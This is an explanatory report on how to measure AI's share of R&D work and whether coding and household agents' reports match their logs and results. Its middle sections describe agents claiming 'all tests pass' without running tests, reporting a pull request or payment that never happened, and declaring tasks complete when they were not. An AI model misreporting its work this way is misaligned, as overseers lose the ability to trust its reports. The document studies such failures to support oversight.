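### Shares of code written by AI

Companies also report how much of their code AI writes. In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May. The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, gives the same figure, while The Decoder put the share at over 90%. Tom's Hardware reported that Google's chief executive said in April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it.

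These percentages are comparable only if the companies count the same thing. One company might count lines and another whole changes. Companies also have to decide whether to credit AI with lines that a person later edited, and with lines that a person began typing and autocomplete finished. If an agent writes 400 lines and an engineer rewrites 40 of them, the code is still 90% AI-written by line count, even if it only worked because of the engineer's changes.

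Version control software records who submitted each code change, so a company can calculate the share submitted by AI without asking a rater to judge each task. Where the code is public and AI tools mark their changes, outsiders can calculate it too. The Next Web reports that Claude Code accounts for 4.5% of all public code changes on GitHub. Outsiders can't do this for Anthropic's own code, which is private.

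Even an accurate count shows only who wrote the code. Tom's Hardware reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Anthropic's essay a "bait and switch" because it demonstrated faster coding under human direction, not a system improving itself. His distinction explains how Claude could write over 80% of the code in May and still lead only 26% of the R&D work in August. An engineer can decide what to build, divide the job into pieces and have Claude write every line, and research also includes work that produces no code.

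A high code share does not imply a large gain in speed either. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job becomes faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Here f is the fraction of the original time spent on the accelerated part, and k is the factor by which that part speeds up. If writing code takes 40% of a project and AI makes it five times as fast, the whole project goes about 1.5 times as fast. Even if writing code took no time at all, the project would go less than 1.7 times as fast. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has run into this limit because human review of code has become the bottleneck. The code share could approach 100% while reviewers fall further behind.

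### OpenAI's "research intern"

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It uses this term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and people still set the research priorities. OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

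*OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that more than half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks needed human intervention. This is consistent with the claim, since an intern works under supervision, but the word "automated" leaves the amount of supervision unclear. On Epoch AI's scale, the same system could be at AL3 or AL4, depending on how closely people direct it.

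The figure also covers only successful tasks, so the success rate is needed to calculate TCR@0, the measure of unassisted completion that Kolluri and colleagues proposed. If 60% of the tasks in that range succeeded, the agent completed fewer than 30% of all tasks in the range without help, but if 90% succeeded, it could have completed up to 45% alone.

An outside reviewer could check OpenAI's figure more easily than Anthropic's index, because interventions are events that anyone with the logs and a definition of "intervention" could recount. The count would still leave out help that a researcher gave by changing the files between runs or by telling a colleague how to rewrite the request.

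### Measures that need other records

*When AI Builds AI*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that existing evidence, including benchmark tests, is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. It says access to such evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". It recommends collecting existing indicators more systematically, developing new ones and designing transparency measures that would give outsiders better access.

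In 2026, GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, proposed a set of metrics based on company data. They include the share of research spending that goes to capital such as computers, how researchers divide their time, and incidents in which AI systems subvert the work they are given. Agent logs could help investigators find such incidents, but measuring spending and researchers' time requires financial records and information from staff.

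| Measure | Main records | What the records leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Human interventions per task | Agents' event logs | Help given outside the logged software |
| Share of actions blocked | The monitor's log | Whether each block or approval was correct |
| Share of code written by AI | History of code changes | Who decided what to build |
| Computing power spent on safety | Records of computing jobs | How to classify work with several purposes |
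| Automation level | Logs, messages and documents | Unrecorded decisions; where one level ends |
| Researchers' use of time | Diaries, surveys or calendars | How much of each task an agent did |
| Capital's share of research spending | Company accounts | Why spending changed |

Anthropic's figures on computing power depend on how research is classified. During the week of 13 to 20 July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI R&D went to safety research, or about 12% if only AI-driven R&D is counted. IT之家 reports that Anthropic considers these estimates conservative because they exclude work that improves both safety and capability. Classifying that work differently would change the percentages even if the work itself stayed the same. A single week may also be unusual, since a large training run could reduce the safety share while it lasts.

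Spending and time can be equally hard to interpret. A company that replaces researchers with agents will spend a larger share of its budget on computers, but so will a company that trains a bigger model with the same staff. Data on researchers' time could help distinguish the two. If agents were taking over research, people would probably spend less time writing code and more time checking agents' work, as Wilmers and colleagues found at Anthropic.

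Epoch AI's list of more than sixty research tasks could make company ratings easier to compare. Anthropic uses Epoch AI's scale but applies it to tasks from its own records. Another laboratory could use the same scale and get a higher score only because it divides routine work into more categories. That difference would disappear if both rated the same published tasks with the same weights. But Epoch AI's list is coarser than Anthropic's 378 categories and would need updating as agents change what researchers do.

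OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes a measure that does not depend on who did the work. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a text. Testers then give it text that it has not seen and calculate its average loss:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(i)

Here N is the number of tokens and p(i) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Better predictions produce a lower loss. On OpenAI's current main test set, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it has since fallen below 0.8.

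The essay argues that developers could use loss to compare the pace of their progress and inform shared safety standards. They would need to test their models on the same text and make sure that no model had seen it in training. Loss is less open to interpretation than an automation level because no rater has to decide who led the work. For the same reason, it does not measure autonomy. It can fall because a company bought more computers, or because its researchers or an agent found a better method.

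## Whether agents' reports match their logs, and logged actions match results

Someone who wants to know what an agent did can read its closing message, its event log, or the files and databases it was supposed to change. But the message may omit or misstate logged actions, and an action logged as successful may not have had the intended result.

### How much of the log a report covers

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' closing messages with their logs in 5,851 coding sessions containing 355,942 tool calls. The sessions come from SWE-chat, the public collection that also supplied the volunteers' turn lengths, and about 83% used Claude Code.

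An AI model first split each message into claims. About 63% of the claims described an action, 32% an outcome such as "the bug is fixed", and 5% something the agent had not done. The researchers then looked for each claim in the log:

1. If a claim named a file or command, a program matched it to the first log entry containing that name.
2. If the agent claimed to have left a file alone, the program counted the claim as supported when no entry touched that file.
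3. If these rules could not settle a claim, an AI rater read it alongside the session's actions and gave a verdict.

The rules settled 45% of the claims and the rater 53%. From the matches, the researchers calculated how much of each log the report left out:

omission = 1 − (log entries that match a claim) / (all log entries)

The invoice agent made five tool calls. It read the invoice, found the order, created the payment, marked the invoice as paid in the ledger and emailed the supplier. It reported, "I checked invoice 2291 against the order and paid it." Each claim can match only one entry, so these two claims match two of the five calls, and omission is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. The report doesn't mention updating the ledger or emailing the supplier.

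Across the 5,115 sessions with both a log and a usable report, the average report left out 90.6% of the logged actions.

Omission scores are high largely because reports are short. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Each claim can match only one log entry, so "I updated the tests" counts as one action even if the agent edited test files 20 times. Even a flawless four-claim report on a 59-action session would have an omission score of 0.93. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge that a report covering every action would be as long as the log. A high omission score is therefore weak evidence that an agent hid anything.

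They also measured how much of a log a reader could rebuild from the report. An AI model read only the report and listed the actions it implied, sorted into six types such as reading, writing and running commands. The score, called F1, compares this list with the log:

F1 = 2m / (r + n)

Here m is the number of actions that match by type, r is the number in the reconstructed list and n is the number in the log. The mean F1 was 0.202, which the paper describes as recovering about a fifth of the log. However, F1 can differ from the share of the log recovered. If a reader lists four actions, all correct, for a log of 59, the score is 8/63, or about 0.13, although the list covers only about 7% of the log. The score also depends heavily on length.

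The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code than in other sessions, so short reports were not a sign of bad work.

A more worrying result is that the further an agent departed from the plan it wrote before starting, the more its report resembled that plan instead of the log. An auditor who relied on such a report could mistake what the agent planned for what it did. However, part of this pattern follows from the way the researchers measured it. They turned the plan, log and report into sequences of action types and calculated how much of the report's sequence also appeared, in order, in each of the other two. If an agent carried out its whole plan in order, any part of the report that matches the plan also matches the log. The report can therefore resemble the plan more than the log only when the agent departed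 from the plan, so the measures of departure and resemblance are not independent.

### Why "all tests pass" is hard to confirm

To confirm an agent's report that all tests pass, a reader has to know which tests the agent ran, what they returned, and whether the agent changed the code afterwards. A list of tool calls shows when the agent started a test program, but the result is in the program's output, which the log may not keep. Even a passing result does not show whether the agent skipped or deleted other tests.

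A log is more useful for casting doubt on an agent's claim about its work than for confirming it. In one session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined, the agent reported "All tests pass", but its commands had only searched the text of the test files and never run a test. Another agent reported that it had created a pull request, a proposal to merge code, but its log contained only commands for inspecting an earlier automated build. These logs make the claims very doubtful, but they do not cover everything. For example, the tests might have run automatically on a server that the scaffold did not monitor.

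### An AI rater that favoured the agent

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also examined how often agents make claims that their logs do not support. Their estimate depended on the AI rater, so they compared its verdicts on 99 claims with judgements hand-coded without knowledge of those verdicts.

| | Rater: supported | Rater: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: supported | 29 | 7 | 36 |
| Human: unsupported | 37 | 26 | 63 |
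| Total | 66 | 33 | 99 |

The two agreed on 55 of the 99 claims (56%). A rater that called every claim unsupported would have agreed with the human judgement on 63 (64%).

If the human judgements are correct, the rater accepted 29 of the 36 supported claims (a sensitivity of 0.81), but it also accepted 37 of the 63 unsupported claims, or 59% (a specificity of 0.41).

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore declined to conclude how often agents make unsupported claims. They report the rater's figure of 35.3% of claims only as a description, and regard it as a lower bound because the rater's errors mostly favoured the agent. Without the check on 99 claims, the figure would have looked reliable because it was based on more than 20,000 claims.

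The formula for correcting a rater's errors would not help much here, because this rater barely separates supported claims from unsupported ones (its J is 0.22). The researchers chose the 99 claims to cover each of the rater's verdicts, so the sample's error rates may not apply to all claims.

The human labels were uncertain too. In an earlier round that allowed a "partial" verdict, 77% of the judgements were "partial". Many claims may have no clear yes-or-no answer, even for a better rater.

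### What a reader can learn from a report

In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured information rather than counting actions. A count gives opening a file the same weight as finding a serious bug. The researchers gave coding agents 37 real software problems and divided each job into four stages: investigate, fix, test, and assess the remaining risk.

At the end of each stage, an AI model extracted facts from the full record of the agent's work and turned them into questions with reference answers. A second copy of the model answered each question twice, once from the agent's reports and once from the full record. An AI judge gave each answer full, half or no credit. Because the questions were the same both times, the difference between the two scores reflects what the model had read.

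| What the reader saw | Average length | Score on 4,799 questions |
|---|---|---|
| The user's instructions and the agent's reports | 6,564 characters | 52.0% |
| Everything shown in the terminal | 25,477 characters | 73.6% |
| The full record, including the agent's reasoning | not given | 92.7% |

The gap between the reports and the full record was 40.7 points. Reading all the terminal output narrowed it to 19.1 points, so a supervisor who read it all would still miss some of what the agent had found out.

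In the 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed that the agent had fixed the problem, the gap was still 34.8 points at the last stage.

Agents could usually supply the missing information when asked. A copy of the agent scored 93.6% on the questions. But a supervisor has to know what to ask. In one task, the agent discovered that changing a password could cause a server error when the user next visited from another device. The agent did not explain this in its reports, so a supervisor would have had no reason to ask about it.

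The most common problem was vagueness. Two people examined a sample of the missing facts and estimated that 55% to 59% of the lost information concerned things the reports mentioned in too little detail, and 34% to 42% concerned things they did not mention at all. For example, one report referred to a test with a fake database program but did not identify the two scripts involved or explain what each one did. Such a vague claim would still count as covering an action in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's omission score.

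Length explains only part of the gap. When an AI model with access to the full record rewrote the reports at about the same length, scores rose from 67% to 75% on the stages compared.

The design favours the full record, because all the questions came from it. Xu and colleagues also dropped the few questions that could not be answered from the full record, but all the exclusions together changed the gap by only about half a point. One model wrote the questions, answered them and did much of the grading. When the researchers repeated the whole process with a model from another company, the gap was 39.8 points.

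It is less clear how much the missing facts matter. Two AI models rated a sample of the questions for relevance to a supervisor's decisions, and the gap was still 36.1 points on those both rated relevant. No human supervisors took part, so the study does not show whether fuller reports would help people catch more mistakes.

### Reading the final state

Even the full record contains only what came back to the scaffold. To find out whether an action worked, a tester has to examine whatever the action was meant to change. State-based tests do this in four steps:

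1. The testers build an environment with a known starting state, such as a calendar with certain appointments in it.
2. They define the correct final state and write a program that checks for it. The agent sees neither.
3. The agent receives a request and tools, and does the work.
4. The program reads the calendar, files or database and compares them with the correct state. The agent's word does not count.

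The check should cover both what the agent was supposed to change and what it was supposed to leave alone. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of marking five unread invoice emails as read. An agent fails if it marks only four of them, or if it marks all five but also marks an unrelated message.

*STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 40 such tests for personal assistants with access to real email, calendar, notes, reminders and files. Eleven models averaged between 47.5 and 77.1 out of 100. In 95.4% of the runs that did not pass, the agent omitted a required change in one of these tools, made it incompletely or made it in the wrong place.

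Liang and colleagues also ran a version of the test in which agents only had to describe the changes in text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 6.9 points higher on this version, and Qwen3.5-Plus scored 4.8 points higher. The researchers conclude that judging an agent by its text overestimates its performance.

A few runs account for this gap. In seven of the 80 comparisons (40 for each model), the score with real tools averaged 77 points lower, which Liang and colleagues attribute to execution failures. Those seven alone add 6.7 points to the average across the 80, more than the average gap of 5.9. Since the main experiment ran each model once per task, a few more or fewer tool failures could have changed the result considerably. Describing a change is also easier than making it, so the comparison does not show how often an agent falsely claims to have made one.

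State-based tests can also be wrong. An AI model wrote these tasks, including the expected final states and the checking programs, and people reviewed them. If the reviewers missed a mistake, an agent could fail the test despite doing the task correctly.

### Finishing a task and reporting it correctly

An agent can complete a task without reporting it, or report success without completing the task. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured both in a simulation of household robots. Twenty models attempted 1,000 short tasks, such as finding an object or turning on a lamp. The models saw only camera images, received no confirmation that an action had worked, and had to finish with a report on the result. Software then compared the report with the state of the simulated room.

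The researchers calculated W, the share of tasks in which the room ended in the right state, and B, the share in which the room ended in the right state and the model also reported it correctly.

| Model | W | B | B/W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 98% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 92% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 84% |

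Doubao and InternVL completed almost the same number of tasks, but their B scores differ by 19.7 points. InternVL completed 225 tasks without reporting them correctly. In 201 of these, it gave no report rather than a false one, because it kept moving around until it ran out of steps.

Claude Sonnet 4 had the opposite problem. It correctly reported most of the tasks it completed, but it gave a false report in 69.9% of all tasks. The difference between W and B does not reflect this because it covers only tasks in which the room ended in the right state. A company that published this difference would also need to publish how often its agent claimed success without achieving it.

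In the ten models that Chen and colleagues analysed in detail, 65% to 88% of false success reports came when the robot had made no progress towards the goal. The researchers could not tell whether the models had misjudged the situation or had used "success" as a way to end the task.

The lack of feedback makes this test harsher than most office work, where tools usually return some status. When the researchers told the models whether an object was out of reach or the path was blocked, Gemini's B score rose by 13 points. Claude Sonnet 4's false claims of success fell by 23 points, but it got little better at the tasks, with its B score rising by less than one point.

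### Reports during the work

Some scaffolds use the model's own statements about its progress to decide whether to continue. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, tested these statements on a public set of simulated customer-service tasks. The agent had to end every message to the customer with a tag for one of four stages: gathering information, ready to act, partly done, or completed. To find the correct tag, the researchers replayed the conversation in a fresh copy of the environment and read its state. The state could not distinguish the first two stages, so they accepted either tag until the agent first changed the environment.

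Eleven models completed the full set of telephone-company tasks. Four usually left out the tag. The table shows the share of correct tags for four of the other seven.

| Model | Before acting | During the work | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 | 91% to 99% | 6% to 12% | 87% to 89% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96% | 42% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 48% |

The older models were usually right at the start and the end but wrong in between. Astra was right throughout the work but often failed to report that it had finished. It would have ranked below GPT-4.1 if only final reports were tested, and scored perfectly if only the middle was.

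The figures for Sol and Astra ignore the extra formatting that both put around their messages. Under the researchers' strict scoring rule, which rejected that formatting, Astra scored zero at every stage.

Most of the errors understated progress. In the five models that did worst during the work, 82% to 90% of the wrong tags gave a stage before the first change, and the rest marked the work complete too early. Understating progress can also cause harm, because if an agent still reports "ready to act" after sending a payment, a supervisor or another program may send it again.

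Some errors at the end may come from different definitions of "completed". When the correct action was to transfer the customer to a person, the test counted the task as complete after the transfer, but a model could reasonably have treated the customer's problem as still unsolved.

Wang and colleagues also wrote 12 scripted scenarios that let them change the circumstances while the task stayed unfinished. In one experiment, they took away a tool the agent needed and assigned the remaining step to another system. False claims of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models. The agents may have meant that their own part was done, which would be true, but a scaffold that treats "completed" as "nothing left to do" would stop too early. The researchers recommend checking progress reports against the state of the environment wherever that state is available.

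### Which failures a log can reveal

The most visible failure is an agent reporting success after a call fails. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "state false report". In its example, an email tool returns an error because the address is invalid, but the agent tells the user it sent the email. The category also covers reports of success when an action is incomplete or its outcome is unknown. The invoice agent's report fits this category because the agent wrote "paid" when the tool had returned "pending".

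A log can reveal this failure without outside evidence if it keeps both the returned status and the agent's report. Finding the failure among thousands of entries is harder. HINTBench contains 596 records of agents' work, most of them synthetic, with 978 unsafe steps of twelve kinds, including false reports. AI models had to find each unsafe step and name the kind of error, and a guess within three steps of the right one counted. In the main comparison, the best model had an F1 score of about 37 out of 100, while trained people averaged 73. These scores cover all twelve kinds of error, so models may do better or worse on false reports alone. The benchmark also can't show how common false reports are, because most of its errors were inserted deliberately.

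A log is much less useful when a call returns success without having the intended effect. Yin and colleagues ran 519 tasks on seven test websites, first normally and then with a modification that made the task harder. In one group of tasks, they made the website reply that it had saved the agent's changes when it had saved nothing. An agent could discover this by reloading the page.

Six agents failed 70% of these runs, with individual failure rates between 62% and 94%. These figures show that agents often accept a confirmation without checking it. The false confirmation did not cause every failure, because the same agents failed about 44% of all tasks even on the normal websites. The figures also don't measure how often real websites confirm changes they have not saved.

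In 75% of the six agents' failures across all the harder versions of the tasks, the agent declared the run finished although a required change was missing. Depending on the agent, 54% to 85% of the runs it declared finished had failed. People's pass rate on a subset of 140 tasks was 10 points lower on the harder versions than on the normal websites, compared with an average drop of 22.9 points for the agents on the full set.

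A false confirmation looks the same in a log as a true one. If the agent reloads the page and finds the old data, the log will contain the contradiction. Otherwise, someone has to query the website's database to detect the error.

An action can also take effect and still be wrong. The agent may change an email it should have left alone, or pay the right amount to the wrong account. The log sometimes contains enough to show the mistake, such as an invoice for €4,800 followed by a payment call for €8,400. But if the agent pays a fraudulent invoice as written, the log contains no such mismatch.

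| What went wrong | Example | What the log contains | Can the log alone reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The call failed and the agent reported success | The bank rejects the payment; the agent reports "paid" | An error, followed by a report that contradicts it | Yes, if it keeps the returned status and the report |
| The call returned success without the intended effect | The tool returns success, but the bank has no payment | A success entry | Only if the agent later checked the result |
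| The effect occurred but was wrong | The money reaches a fraudster | A success entry with the amount and account | Only if the request or another entry exposes the mistake |

Comparing the log with the payment service's records shows which logged payments never happened, even if nobody knows whether the payments were correct. Incorrect payments take more work to find. In a benchmark, the testers decide on the correct result before the agent starts, but for a real invoice, someone has to investigate the supplier and the delivery.

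## What happens to agents' work after the log ends

Suppose a coding agent changes a shop's checkout page, the tests pass, and the log of the run ends with "success" on 3 March. On 5 March a maintainer, who helps decide what goes into the project's code, asks a colleague to rewrite half of the change. The team merges the result on 9 March, then reverts it on 20 March because customers can no longer pay with gift cards. A repaired version comes out in April, and few people download it. The log contains none of this because the agent had already finished. A state-based test at the end of the run would miss these events too.

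Other systems record these later events, but each record has gaps.

| Later record | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pull request | Whether the team accepted the change | Checks that nobody wrote down |
| Revert | That the team undid a change | Faults that the team repaired with a new change |
| Defect report | That someone noticed a problem | Often, which change caused it |
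| Release | That a new version came out | Whether anyone uses it |
| Downloads or ratings | That people obtained the product | Whether a particular change mattered to them |

### Joining a log to later records

As with payment records, an agent's log is easiest to match with later records when both contain the same identifier. Developers save code changes in bundles called commits, each with its own identifier. If an agent's log contains a commit's identifier, a researcher can find the pull request that included the commit, check whether the team merged or reverted it, and look for the release that contained it.

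Without such a log, researchers have to infer which work came from agents. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It identified users of Claude Code by a configuration file that the agent reads, users of OpenAI's Codex by a prefix in the names of its code branches, and users of GitHub's autonomous agent by the account that submits its pull requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used more direct data from a single software company, including logs from two coding tools and a label that the company attaches to pull requests it attributes to AI.

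Both methods miss some users. The company's tool logs recorded no AI use by 113 developers, but 36 of them had submitted at least one pull request with the AI label. Treating these 36 as non-users makes the effect of AI look smaller than it is. The public traces that Demirer and colleagues relied on identified only 24% of the users of GitHub's autonomous agent. *Agent or Human?* (2026) addresses how to detect agents' commits that have no authorship signature. Like any other rater, such a detector makes mistakes that researchers have to measure and correct.

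Recent work has also had less time to fail. Suppose a team reverts 10% of its agent's changes, always 45 days after merging them. It merges 100 changes in January and 400 in March. By 31 March it has reverted ten of January's changes and none of March's, so the revert rate appears to be 2%. Agent use is growing quickly, so agents' code is often newer than the human code beside it, and a simple comparison of revert rates favours the agents. Following every change for the same number of days removes this bias, but a 14-day window would still miss all the reverts in this example.

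A third difficulty is that developers who use agents differ from those who don't. At the company He and colleagues studied, early adopters submitted far more pull requests even before they adopted AI. Similar differences can affect comparisons of how often people review pull requests. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests at 224 organisations and found that people typically reviewed a smaller share of those with traces of AI than of those without, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that it reflected who submitted the changes more than whether they used AI.

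### Whether maintainers would accept code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. An automated grader runs tests on an agent's code and marks the problem as solved if they pass. METR compared this grader with human judgement in *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes), 265 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

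The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, so an agent with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agent patches that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's standards, some broke other code, and some did not solve the problem.

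Dividing by 0.68 corrects for good patches that maintainers reject, but not for bad patches that they accept. In the terms of Rogan and Gladen's formula, it assumes a specificity of 1. If maintainers accepted 10% of bad patches, the agent with 34% would have a corrected score of 41% instead of 50%:

(0.34 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.68 + 0.90 − 1) ≈ 0.41

Other features of the test made it harder for the agents than normal work. Each agent had one attempt and received no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after review. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better. The study is good evidence that test pass rates overstate how often code is ready to merge, but it doesn't show how often an agent would succeed if it could revise its patch after a round of review.

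Not every merge involves as careful a judgement as those four maintainers made. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agents' pull requests in popular repositories, though it notes that maintainers may have looked at the code without leaving a record. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests produced jointly by people and AI had no outside review or comment. Counting merges as human approval would therefore overstate how much of the code a second person is known to have checked.

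### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months. The company measured productivity by merged pull requests per engineer per month. He et al. obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis, so the results are more independent than a company's own report. The data are confidential, so outsiders cannot check them.

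Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. Other changes at the company during that period may have contributed, so AI did not necessarily cause the whole increase.

To estimate AI's contribution, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption with that of colleagues in the same months. A simple version of their model is:

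log(pull requests) = developer's usual level + effect of the month + β × (uses AI this month)

The estimate of β was 0.201, or a 22% increase (e^0.201 ≈ 1.22). This is an average over all the months in which people used AI, and the gain grew with use. The researchers' main result, which came from adding a term for accumulated use, was an estimated gain of 1.46 times at April 2026 levels. Higher output may have caused some of the accumulated use, because developers who produce more also accumulate more AI-written code. Two stricter methods, which compared adopters only with colleagues who had not yet adopted, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, but neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. The evidence that AI raised output is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular amount.

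The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, so developers are unlikely to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. The increase does not show that the extra lines were useful, since AI can write longer code for the same job.

The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, though He and colleagues describe merge and revert rates as roughly flat. If those rates applied to the two monthly averages, unmerged pull requests per developer rose from about 1.9 to 6.6. Revert pull requests per developer also grew, by a factor of 1.4 at April 2026 usage, but total pull requests grew faster, so the share that were reverts did not rise.

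Both rates are weak measures of quality here because the company changed how it reviewed code. The share of pull requests with a human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. A stable merge rate could mean that the code stayed as good or that the checks became easier to pass.

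The study also found that in the seven days after an AI-labelled pull request was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other pull requests. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so most of the difference is probably because the developer was busier. The researchers could not see which files each fix changed, and they had no defect reports or release records. The results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they cannot rule out faults that take months to appear.

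He and colleagues call their estimates an "upper envelope" because the company was unusually well suited to AI tools: it was young, did not limit spending on them, and had many new repositories. The average gain from adoption was 44% in repositories created since 2022, but only 12% in older ones, where it was not statistically significant. A company with mostly older code, such as a bank with thirty-year-old software, would probably gain less.

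### How long agent-written code survives

A revert usually removes a whole change at once. More often, developers rewrite part of it later. Researchers can measure this by following each line of code:

survival after t days = lines still present after t days / lines originally merged

Comparing the survival rates of agents' and people's code requires the same follow-up time for both, and similar files, because developers rewrite some parts of a product far more often than others. A low survival rate may mean that the code was faulty or that the product changed direction, while a high one may mean that the code was good or that developers had no reason to change it because nobody used it.

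He and colleagues cite mixed evidence on this. Popescu and others found that autonomous agents' code "churns" more than human code, meaning that developers change it again more often. In a controlled experiment, Borg and others found no loss of maintainability when new developers took over code that people had written with AI. The two results are compatible, since code can change often and still be easy to change. Autonomous agents may also produce different code from people working with an AI assistant.

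### From code to releases and downloads

Demirer and colleagues tracked work past the merge. They compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; interactive agents, which work alongside the developer; and autonomous agents, which complete an assigned task remotely. Besides public GitHub data, they used confidential Microsoft data on who used GitHub's AI tools.

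They matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active exactly one year earlier. Developers in the same year made a poor comparison group because many may have used AI privately. Both members of a pair had to be active on the matching date, since people often try a new tool when they are starting a busy period. The effect for each pair is:

effect = (adopter's output after / before) − (match's output after / before)

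For example, if an adopter goes from 10 to 22 commits a week and the match goes from 10 to 11, the effect is 2.2 − 1.1 = 1.1, or 110%. The table shows the average effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
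| Repositories worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not reported |

Adding the tools' effects on commits gives the paper's headline increase of about 180%, and adding their effects on releases gives 30%. Only the commit total includes autonomous agents, because the paper reports no release effect for these agents, which cannot publish a release themselves. Without them, commits increase by about 145%, still almost five times the increase in releases.

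Adopters and their matches followed similar trends before adoption, which supports the comparison. Demirer and colleagues also applied the method to two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, but commits rose 23% after people adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software. Some of the apparent effect of AI may therefore come from people adopting tools during busy periods, but probably not most of it.

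The figure for releases is less certain than the figure for commits. The method divides by a developer's earlier output, so it excludes anyone who had released nothing in the 11 weeks before adoption, including people who published their first software with an agent's help. Only 2,800 of the 17,346 Claude Code adopters in the commit analysis remained. The effect also varied by tool, from 29% for Claude Code to close to zero for GitHub's interactive agent and Codex.

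Demirer and colleagues examined four marketplaces to see whether people used the additional software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. New Chrome extensions and Android apps also increased, but SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed little change. Total use of new products in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces. For iPhone apps, they measured use by the number of ratings because they could not observe downloads.

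These are totals for whole marketplaces and do not show which apps agents helped to write. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, but the number of apps that found an audience may also have risen. If the number of new apps doubled, the number with at least ten ratings would have risen by about a third (2 × 14/21).

### Wasted work, bottlenecks or delay

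Demirer and colleagues attribute the fall from code to releases mainly to bottlenecks in the steps that people still do, such as review, testing and publishing. Their model treats software as a chain in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort. If the earlier output grows by a factor A, the next stage grows by:

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how much the stage depends on the earlier output, and σ measures how easily that output can replace human effort. The researchers estimated θ at 0.75 and σ at 0.25, so ρ is −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, so the model predicts 1.54 times as many files, close to the actual 1.51. Repeating the calculation for the later stages gives a 9% increase in releases. The actual increase was 10%.

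This close fit is only modest evidence for a bottleneck because the researchers chose both values to fit the autocomplete results. The model fits the results for interactive agents less well. Even with unlimited code, it predicts at most a 59% increase in files, but the actual increase was 187%. Demirer and colleagues reasonably suggest that, unlike autocomplete, these agents also help with later stages.

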